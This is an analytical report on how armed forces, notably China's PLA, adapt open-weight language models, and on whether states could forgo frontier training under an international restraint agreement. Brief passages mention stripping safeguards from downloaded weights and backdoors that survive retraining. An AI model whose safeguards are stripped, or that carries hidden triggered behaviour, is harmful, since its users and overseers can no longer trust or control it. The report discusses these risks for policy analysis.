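# Military and intelligence use of open-weight language models, and whether it lets states forgo frontier training

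## Open-weight models and what an AI agreement would ask states to give up

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it, such as answers, summaries, translations and working code. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that its developer repeatedly adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet. Armed forces and intelligence services are among those who download them. This bears on a proposal in AI governance for an international restraint agreement, under which states would forgo frontier training, the training of new general models at least as capable as the best existing ones. A military might lose rather little under such an agreement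 if open-weight models serve it well enough, but few defence ministries will want their government to sign if they do not.

### What a developer publishes and cannot take back

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, so users can reach the model only through a service or under contract. OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, draws the same distinction in its ranking *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, and adds that whoever has the weights can host the model on their own machines and customise it.

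People often loosely call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which defines the term for software, also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, none met that requirement. Research groups come closer. Artificial Analysis gives a version of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, 89 out of 100 for openness, but that model has seven billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. A military that downloads one of the strong models can therefore inspect and alter every weight without knowing what text the model was trained on.

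The developer of a closed model can change it or cut off a customer within hours. Once a model's weights are published and copied to other countries, the developer cannot change or withdraw those copies, whatever the licence says. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run the model unmonitored. AISI also lists advantages for users, who send no data back to the developer and build on a model that no provider can alter or shut down. Nearly all of this is attractive to a defence ministry. Publication also limits what a treaty can do, because states that agree not to train new models still could not recall weights already published.

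### Adaptation and frontier training

Adaptation changes how an existing model performs without training a new base model, the general-purpose model that a full training run produces. The most direct method is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Engineers might train the model on several thousand questions about military doctrine paired with good answers, which adjusts the weights so that the model's own answers follow the vocabulary, formats and judgements in those examples.

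Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. A search program finds passages relevant to the user's question in a store of documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. If a clerk adds this morning's reports to the store, the model can use them the same morning, sooner than fine-tuning would allow.

Software known as a scaffold lets the model use tools such as a database, a map or a code interpreter. The scaffold runs the tool the model calls, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. A model that works in such a loop is called an agent. Most serious applications combine all of these methods.

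Frontier training takes far more computation than fine-tuning. It starts from random numbers, occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and produces the general ability that every adaptation relies on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. K2.5 was not the most capable model of its day. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a fine-tuning run by multiplying six by the number of weights in use at any moment and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the dataset. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights at a time, so fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, roughly one ninety-thousandth of the K2.5 figure.

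The number of operations, though, is a poor guide to which training runs count as frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Epoch labels this figure speculative, but it is some 86 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, and the Chinese model scored about the same six months later. A treaty that capped training at 10^25 operations would have prohibited Grok 4 but allowed Kimi K2.5. A definition based on capability would avoid this problem, but a state could then comply while still training near-frontier models, which trail the best closed models by months rather than years. Negotiators would have to decide whether to allow that.

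### Why classified and battlefield networks favour a local copy

Anyone who uses a closed model as a service sends their questions to the developer's computers. Classified work cannot be done this way because it happens on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to public ones. The developer may agree to install a copy inside the secure network, but the ministry using it then depends on the company's consent, its terms of use and its willingness to keep the copy up to date. A ministry that has downloaded a model's weights can run it without asking anyone's permission.

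In the field, a model running on a computer in a vehicle or command post needs no data link. This is an advantage because an enemy can jam a link, and a radio transmission can give away the sender's position.

But the best open models are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026 has 2.8 trillion weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026), each of which takes up between half a byte and two bytes, depending on how precisely the developer stores it. The file is about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), while the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, ask for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A defence ministry can fit that hardware in a data centre but not in a truck. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the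 best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier of up to a year before. A unit in the field should expect a lag closer to that than to the shorter ones in headlines.

### How far open models lag

Those shorter lags are for the strongest open models running on ample hardware. Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when open and closed models reach a given level. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 152. Google's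 Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level the previous November, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the difference between three months and four is too uncertain to rely on. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, a research non-profit that scores models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time.

The other common yardstick is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). At the end of April 2026, the best open models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). By Mozilla's figures, current to 1 September, the gap had narrowed to three points. Artificial Analysis then revised its tests, and Claude Fable 5.1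 scored 53 on the September leaderboard.

In late October the company rebuilt the index. Tests whose questions or answers are hidden from developers now carry 60% of the weight. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the strongest open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The gap was larger for models that anyone could download, because Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro but not yet published its weights. The best downloadable model that day scored 32.

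Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the French company Mistral released those of Mistral Large 4 the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The headline's claim of a match rests partly on tests of financial work, and the general index does not support it. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The open-model scores below come from the mid-November version of Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models"). The last column is calculated at half a byte per weight, and real files are somewhat larger.

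| Model | Developer | Score | Weights | Approximate file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 65 | not public | not public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 33 | 552 billion | 276 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 32 | 753 billion | 377 GB |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 31 | 594 billion | 297 GB |
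| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 20 | 27 billion | 14 GB |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection, US | 18 | 501 billion | 251 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | 14 | 120 billion | 60 GB |

Much of the jump in October came from the change of test rather than any change in the models, probably because developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to questions that are already public. Similarly, *how far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests show the same trend over time. It also notes that testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese open models through third-party hosts, and that a host that runs a model badly lowers its score. This could explain part of the difference between public and private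 results, but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The time lag varies from one release to the next, from roughly two months to roughly six for several of the flagship open models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a second Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index, which scores models from different years on the same scale. For each open release, he counted the days since the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. After release, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026.

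Raschka counts only public models, and a closed developer may have had the same ability in-house well before selling it. The leading open-weight model is also Chinese. The best American one by his measure, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that will not run Chinese weights roughly doubles its lag. Particular skills can also trail by more than the average, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one example. Tom's Hardware suggests that the general gap could grow to nine months if American export controls and countermeasures against copying remain effective. On present evidence, three to four months is a fair estimate for the strongest open models in general use, though there is some reason to suspect it is too low.

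### What a defence ministry would lose by signing

If states signed a restraint agreement that banned frontier training but left them free to use and adapt models that were already public, a defence ministry could keep using the models it had downloaded. Its engineers could still fine-tune them, connect them to the ministry's archives and build agents around them, all on systems with no outside connection.

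States would give up the supply of better models. A lag of a few months is bearable today partly because open-weight models keep catching up. The level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached at the start of September was available as a free download by early November. Under an agreement that everyone kept, closed models would also stop improving, and the gap in ability on the day of signature would remain. If states had signed on 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 would have stood at 368 on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, and the better model would have belonged to an American company. The others could make up most of that difference only if the treaty allowed near-frontier training.

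States would give up different things under an AI agreement. The United States would keep the best existing models within its borders but give up their successors. China would give up trying to overtake the United States. Most countries have no frontier developer and would not have carried out frontier training runs anyway, but they would lose the free models that other developers' runs would have produced.

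How much the ministry would lose under an agreement depends on what it wants a model for. If it wants to translate intelligence reports and route supplies, it would lose whatever work open-weight models cannot do even when its engineers have adapted them well. If it wants to stay ahead of an adversary, its loss would depend on whether the adversary also signs and complies.

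## Four views on whether a state can do without frontier training

Defence officials, developers and scholars hold four views on whether a state can do without frontier training. Some think adapted open-weight models are enough, while others think a state must stay at the frontier. Advocates of sovereign AI say a state must train its own models but need not lead. Some writers on AI agreements suggest a state may stop frontier training if it can restart quickly.

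Few of these people were writing about what a restraint agreement would mean for armed forces. The makers of military models wanted customers, Pentagon leaders were setting procurement rules, and European politicians were reacting to the loss of an American service. The arguments below are therefore partly reconstructions. Most of the premises come from these people's own texts, but the step from those premises to a conclusion about a restraint agreement usually does not. The conclusion in each list fails without the premise in italics, which is also the one opponents have most reason to deny.

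### Adapted open models are enough

1. Most of what armed forces and intelligence services want from a language model is staff, language and analysis work, such as drafting orders, translating documents and summarising reports.
2. Open-weight models can do this work once engineers have adapted them with military data.
3. The main obstacles are access to data, integration with existing systems and testing, and a better model would remove none of them.
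4. *Once a model does the work well enough, a more capable one adds little to a state's security, even if a rival has it.*
5. A restraint agreement would leave states free to run and adapt the weights they already hold.
6. So a state can forgo frontier training at little cost to its security.

Companies that build small models for soldiers argue for adapting open-weight models. Tyler Saltsman heads EdgeRunner AI, an American company whose models run without a network connection. In Fox Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use*, he says that ChatGPT and other frontier models are "too generalized" and lack military expertise. In Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, he says that the American military needs open-weight models fine-tuned on mission data, which it can run on air-gapped networks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company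 Nvidia, argues that open models improve safety and security, according to TechSpot. Neither man says that frontier training could stop. Both have a commercial interest in what they recommend, since EdgeRunner sells models for military use and Nvidia supplies the chips and has its own family of open-weight models.

Other supporters care more about control. Roslyn Layton, a technology policy researcher writing for Federal News Network, values open-weight models because officials can inspect them, test them for bias and check that they follow the rules of engagement. She wants them used alongside models from suppliers including OpenAI and Google, so her argument does not show that open models would be enough alone. Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that a government holding the weights has a capability no vendor can withdraw, and that open models have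 already caught up with closed ones for most tasks. The private test scores in the previous section are evidence against parity.

Grogan's better argument is that developers now get much of a model's ability after the initial training, by training it further on feedback, letting it reason for longer before it answers, and connecting it to tools. He says OpenAI used less computation for the initial training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. If he is right, a ministry could keep getting more out of an unchanged base model. This would make a treaty harder to negotiate, because states could use heavy fine-tuning to get around a ban on frontier training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors check that medium-scale training uses only approved methods, and some military fine-tuning might fall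 under that rule.

The Pentagon's own statements support the claim about obstacles. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department's data advantage is worthless if developers and operators cannot exploit the data. He gave officials seven days to justify any refusal of a data request from the department's AI office, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by law. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the strategy as a bet that whichever side learns and fields fastest will win. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, concedes in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the department has never used AI to its full potential.

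This helps the argument only until the ministry has sorted out its data and testing. A better model is of little use to soldiers today if they cannot get at the data, but once those problems are solved, the quality of the model will limit the work. The argument then needs the italicised premise, which expresses the idea of sufficiency, that a capability is worth what it lets a state do, so beyond some level the state does not need more.

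*Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, is the nearest published defence of sufficiency. They conclude that states do not need to own the frontier to secure their critical systems, and that much defensive cyber work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which software to patch first, does not require the best model. But they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better. They are writing about export controls and assume that the frontier keeps advancing. An agreement that stopped it would remove part of the concern about attackers.

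The premise about what an agreement would allow comes from a different literature. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that prohibits training above a set amount of computation but lets people run existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. The paper is about whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later want to. It does not argue that defence ministries would be content with old models, so that step in the argument is a reconstruction.

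### A state must stay at the frontier

1. Language models will affect how quickly and how well armed forces plan, gather intelligence and attack or defend computer networks.
2. *A model's military worth depends on how it compares with an adversary's.*
3. Some tasks become possible only with the most capable models, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones.
4. A rival may go on improving its models, openly or in secret, whatever it has signed.
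5. So a state needs models at least as good as its rivals', and the state or its companies must keep training them.

Pentagon leaders hold this view more or less openly. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He says the department cannot work with models that are months or years old, and he wants the latest ones in use within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to meet that deadline is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. He considers moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. According to TechSpot, Michael has said the aim is an "unfair advantage".

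The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives presidential authority to the same aim. In it Donald Trump promises a "decisive and enduring" advantage over all adversaries and tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available without delay. The aim is relative advantage, the value a capability has because a rival's is weaker, so no level of ability could satisfy it once an adversary had matched it.

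Hegseth and Trump are telling the government to buy and use frontier models, not to train one. They don't need to order training because American companies already do it. Under a restraint agreement, the Pentagon could comply with the 30-day rule indefinitely by using the same model, but Hegseth clearly doesn't intend that. Trump's memorandum also directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, so a government can use open models heavily and still insist on having the best closed ones.

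McFaul and Bresnick, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, come closer than most to linking military adaptation with frontier training. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they argue that because China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy systems built on models from commercial Chinese developers, slowing those developers by restricting their chips would also slow the PLA. They want tighter export controls and do not discuss restraint agreements. But if they are right, the supply of new base models matters even to a military that only adapts open ones.

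Because Chinese frontier training strengthens the PLA, an American official has a reason to want it stopped, by treaty if necessary, but also a reason to keep American training going. If a model's military value depended only on how it compared with a rival's, a halt that both sides observed would preserve their relative positions, and that premise alone would give neither a reason to refuse. The obvious further reason to refuse is distrust of the rival. Another is dissatisfaction with one's present rank, which would weigh more with China than with the United States. The premise that some tasks require a frontier model supports a reason to train that does not depend on rivals, because a model that could find flaws in a country's own software might be worth having even if every rival had stopped.

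### A state must train its own models but need not lead

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. By then many European politicians had concluded that Europe needed its own models. In Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compares AI to electricity and warns that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Euronews (2026) reports that the far-right French politician Jordan Bardella and a European Commission spokesperson agreed.

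For a defence ministry the argument runs as follows.

1. Armed forces will come to depend on language models.
2. A foreign government or company can cut off access to a closed model overnight.
3. *Downloading open weights does not end the dependence, because a foreign developer chose how the model behaves and decides whether to publish the next one.*
4. A state can train a useful model without matching the best.
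5. So a state must go on training domestic models, meaning models trained from the start under its own control or that of a company on its territory, and should refuse any agreement that forbids this.

The American government has the same fear about its own suppliers. Trump's memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and suggests contract clauses as one way to ensure this. Such a clause would have been little help to European customers in June, because Anthropic was obeying the American government.

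Most of the politicians' statements, however, support downloading a model as much as training one. A ministry that fears losing Claude could install Kimi or Mistral and never face a cut-off. Advocates of domestic training must therefore show what is wrong with downloaded weights. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council warns against abandoning model development for applications "under the pretext that foundation models are readily available". It wants France and Europe to build up frontier research and reserve part of their public supercomputers for it. Its reasons are autonomy, control of data, talent and economic competitiveness, and it mentions security mainly when discussing cyber defence.

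*Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a fully open model for search, gives a more technical reason. It argues that weights alone may not give an organisation the control it wants, because the organisation still depends on choices made earlier in the model's development. For example, a Chinese model may deny the Tiananmen massacre. Engineers can retrain a model to correct such answers, but good results on the behaviours they test do not prove that they have removed every unwanted one, including any backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger). The paper discusses organisations in general, but a defence ministry has more reason than most to worry about such behaviour.

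Asian advocates tend to ask for less. *Sovereign AI* (2025), which considers developing economies such as India, treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. Its formula combines four elements, among them computing infrastructure and control over models, and includes a measure of openness that runs from 0 for a closed country to 1 for a highly connected one. A planner decides how much weight to give sovereignty. On this account, a country with its own data centres and a downloaded model already has some sovereignty, and a domestic model would add more. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Indian support for Sarvam, whose models serve Indian languages, and Japanese funding for models to fall back on. According to TechSpot, South Korea has involved an American company, Reflection, in a government-supported project to develop models for its market. That may be sensible policy, but models developed with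 a foreign company are domestic only in a loose sense.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most states can go much further. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They recommend that most governments spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on computers to run open-weight or licensed models, keep local copies of the weights, and fine-tune them for national needs for a few million dollars each. But their objection is to training at the leaders' pace, and they say a determined state can always build last year's model because better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Last year's model may be enough for a state that does not need to lead.

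This view is compatible with a restraint agreement only if the agreement permits training below the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes restricting research that contributes to frontier development, so a government that took the French council's advice on frontier research would have trouble complying. But an agreement would weaken one reason for training at home, because foreign developers could not withhold a better model if nobody were allowed to train one.

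### A state may stop if it can restart quickly

1. The chief military danger in stopping is that a rival breaks the agreement and gains a decisive lead before anyone can respond.
2. Inspectors or intelligence services would notice a breach early.
3. *A state that had kept its chips, staff, data and know-how could resume training and catch up before the rival's lead became decisive.*
4. An agreement can allow states to keep these things and to withdraw at short notice.
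5. So a state can stop frontier training now without giving up the power to answer a rival later.

A state's chips, staff, data and know-how make up its latent training capacity. A state that holds this capacity without using it resembles a country that could build nuclear weapons but has not. The economist Gan (2026) gives the most exact statement of the condition in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writing that restraint addresses the fear of falling behind only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. He then works out how much time there would be.

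In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because 81% of its progress at first comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this contribution falls to zero as the gap closes. If both countries stop but keep adding chips, so that computing power doubles every six months, the gap in ability stays the same, but a secret programme could close it faster with each month of the pause. By month 24 it would need only 5.74 months. The less time there is to respond, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating. After 18.9 months of the pause, a secret programme would need 6.89 months to close the gap, and the necessary inspection would cost as much as the countries gain by cooperating.

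That is well short of the pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, halving the cost of inspection would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would make cooperation unworkable from the start. Cooperation is harder between rivals of similar strength. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

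Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The mechanism is more plausible than the figure, because the same chips that would let an honest state restart quickly would help a dishonest one advance quickly. On this reasoning, an agreement should probably halt the growth of chip stocks as well as the training.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so the notice period should give the signatories time to stay ahead. But four months could be too long if another signatory is cheating. Gan subtracts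 the delay before a country acts from the time it has to respond, so a state that had to wait out Finke's notice period in month 24 would use up most of its 5.74-month response time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secrecy, which would help somewhat with detection. These might include tracking the location of AI chips and banning data centres on submarines or in bunkers. But the paper's proposals are mostly meant to preserve the ability to stop, not to allow a quick restart. Years of limits on frontier research would erode the know-how needed to restart.

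The ability to restart quickly also raises a safety objection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning by the AI Futures Project that computing power left idle under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. In the paper's example, a 12-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. A fast restart would reassure a defence ministry, but people who wanted the agreement for safety might see it as the main thing to prevent. None of these authors argues that a defence ministry should sign because it could restart, so that conclusion too is a reconstruction. Gan comes closest, but he gives the condition for a safe halt without claiming that any government now meets it.

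### Where the views part

Some of the disagreements are about facts, and tests or experience could narrow them:

1. How much military work can an adapted open-weight model do, and is the remainder important enough to affect a war?
2. Once a ministry has solved its problems with data, integration and testing, how much does a better base model add?
3. Can a ministry establish by its own tests that weights trained abroad are safe to rely on? If it can, much of the security case for domestic training goes.
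4. Will developers go on publishing strong weights for as long as the frontier keeps moving?
5. How long would a state need to restart frontier training, and how long would a secret programme need to gain a decisive lead?

The others are strategic, and depend on what states want and what they expect of each other:

1. Does a model that does its job lose military worth when a rival gets a better one? Believers in sufficiency say that it mostly does not, and Pentagon leaders act as if it does.
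2. Would a rival keep the agreement, and would its breach come to light in time?
3. Is a state content with the place in which a halt would fix it?
4. Would the agreement permit near-frontier training? European governments could then sign and still build their own models, but each such project would also keep alive the skills and equipment for going further.

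## Chinese military use, from Llama to DeepSeek

Much of the public evidence on how armed forces adapt open-weight models comes from China. PLA researchers publish in journals and file patents, and PLA units advertise many of their purchases on a public website. The first case to attract wide attention was a chatbot that two military researchers and four university colleagues built from an American model.

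### ChatBIT

In June 2024 a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) published a paper on a model called ChatBIT. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted a model that could answer questions on open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news sites and social media. They argued in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024) that general models were unsuitable because they too often made things up. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights.

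They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers built from the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 100. A model trained on military dialogues tends to use the same phrases as a military reference answer, whether or not its facts are right. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

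The sample answers are a little more informative. Cheung (2024) describes two of them in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. When asked to explain two Chinese measures of a weapon's value in combat, ChatBIT gave a detailed answer and Vicuna a shallow one. But ChatBIT's authors chose the examples, and an analyst could have answered the first question from the laboratory's website.

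Reports differ on which Llama the team used. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the Reuters story that made ChatBIT known abroad, identifies the model as Llama 2 13B and dates its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Cheung also mentions Llama 2, but cites the February 2023 paper that introduced the first version. The ChatBIT abstract gives the model only as "LLaMA-13B", so the team more likely used the first version.

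Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Some accounts also mistakenly apply the 90% figure to ChatBIT itself. Cheung applies it to Vicuna-13B, the only rival the abstract names. The figure is doubtful even for Vicuna, because its developers claimed in March 2023 that it had about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, as judged by GPT-4.

Nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. The researchers did not say whether it had, and Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities. The paper describes strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore later. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in a normal training run. She was probably right that so small a dataset could not make the model much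 more capable in general, but the comparison is slightly unfair because fine-tuning needs far less data than initial training. The records could still teach the model military vocabulary and some facts, which was roughly what the team wanted.

Meta's terms, as Pomfret and Pang quote them, prohibit using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta could do little more than object, because the weights were already public. Meta has since allowed American defence agencies to use Llama.

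ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds the PLA's aircraft, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made moment-to-moment adjustments. According to Cheung, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by 25–31% in a simulation. Researchers at NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker, worked on using the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises. In both projects the model worked inside a simulation, where its mistakes could do no harm.

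### From Llama to Chinese models

Chinese military researchers were already using domestic models alongside Llama in 2024. In December of that year, Geng, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, and colleagues applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. *Artificial Eyes*, Haver's 2025 study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that the application mentions Llama and three Chinese model families: ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan. In October, a NORINCO institute had applied for a patent on an intelligence model that it proposed to fine-tune from ChatGLM. The same month, the PLA issued a procurement notice for GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, to run on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

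The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. The earliest PLA and defence-industry procurement documents Haver found that mention DeepSeek date from February, and most of the others date from March to May. She found far fewer mentions of ChatGLM or Qwen.

Two later reviews looked at the same trend. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) draws on a search of the PLA's procurement website. Reuters examined tenders, patents and papers for a story that the Taipei Times carried in October 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published larger studies of all the PLA's AI purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses contract award notices, and *China's Military AI Wish List*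 (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants and invites bids.

| Study | Documents | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | PLA and defence-industry procurement records | Mostly late 2023 to May 2025 | Over 150 mentions of DeepSeek, including repeats |
| Cheung and Lau | Several hundred PLA tenders | Six months of 2025 | Dozens ask for tools that use DeepSeek |
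| Taipei Times (Reuters) | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | Tenders from 2025, patents from two years | 12 tenders point to DeepSeek, one to Qwen |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 notices of AI-related awards | January 2023 to December 2024 | 1,560 different winners |
| Probasco and colleagues | Thousands of requests for proposals | January 2023 to December 2024 | AI sought in every domain of war |
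| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related procurement documents | About three years to April 2026 | Requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others |

The DeepSeek counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Haver counted mentions, several of which can come from one document. Cheung and Lau counted distinct documents, while Reuters counted only tenders its reporters had seen and could not verify all of Jamestown's. The sets probably overlap, so the totals should not be added together. Haver's and Reuters' comparisons suggest that the PLA preferred DeepSeek to its Chinese rivals in 2025, but none of the three counts shows that the PLA bought DeepSeek tools on a large scale. Cheung and Lau note that the PLA's website posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen DeepSeek notices in six months are a very small share.

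The two large CSET studies do not cover the move to DeepSeek, because their data stop in December 2024, a month before R1 appeared. They also include every kind of AI, such as image recognition and drone control, so the 2,857 awards are not a count of language-model contracts. The studies are more useful for showing who supplies the PLA. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most awards were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. But of the 338 organisations with at least two awards, almost three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools.

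The PLA depends on leading commercial developers to train models and on many smaller companies to turn those models into military tools. The smaller companies could continue under an agreement to limit frontier training, since none of them would need to train frontier models. Inspectors would find the companies' work hard to track, but they would have little reason to track it if the treaty allowed existing models to be adapted.

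### Why DeepSeek, and what PLA experts dislike about it

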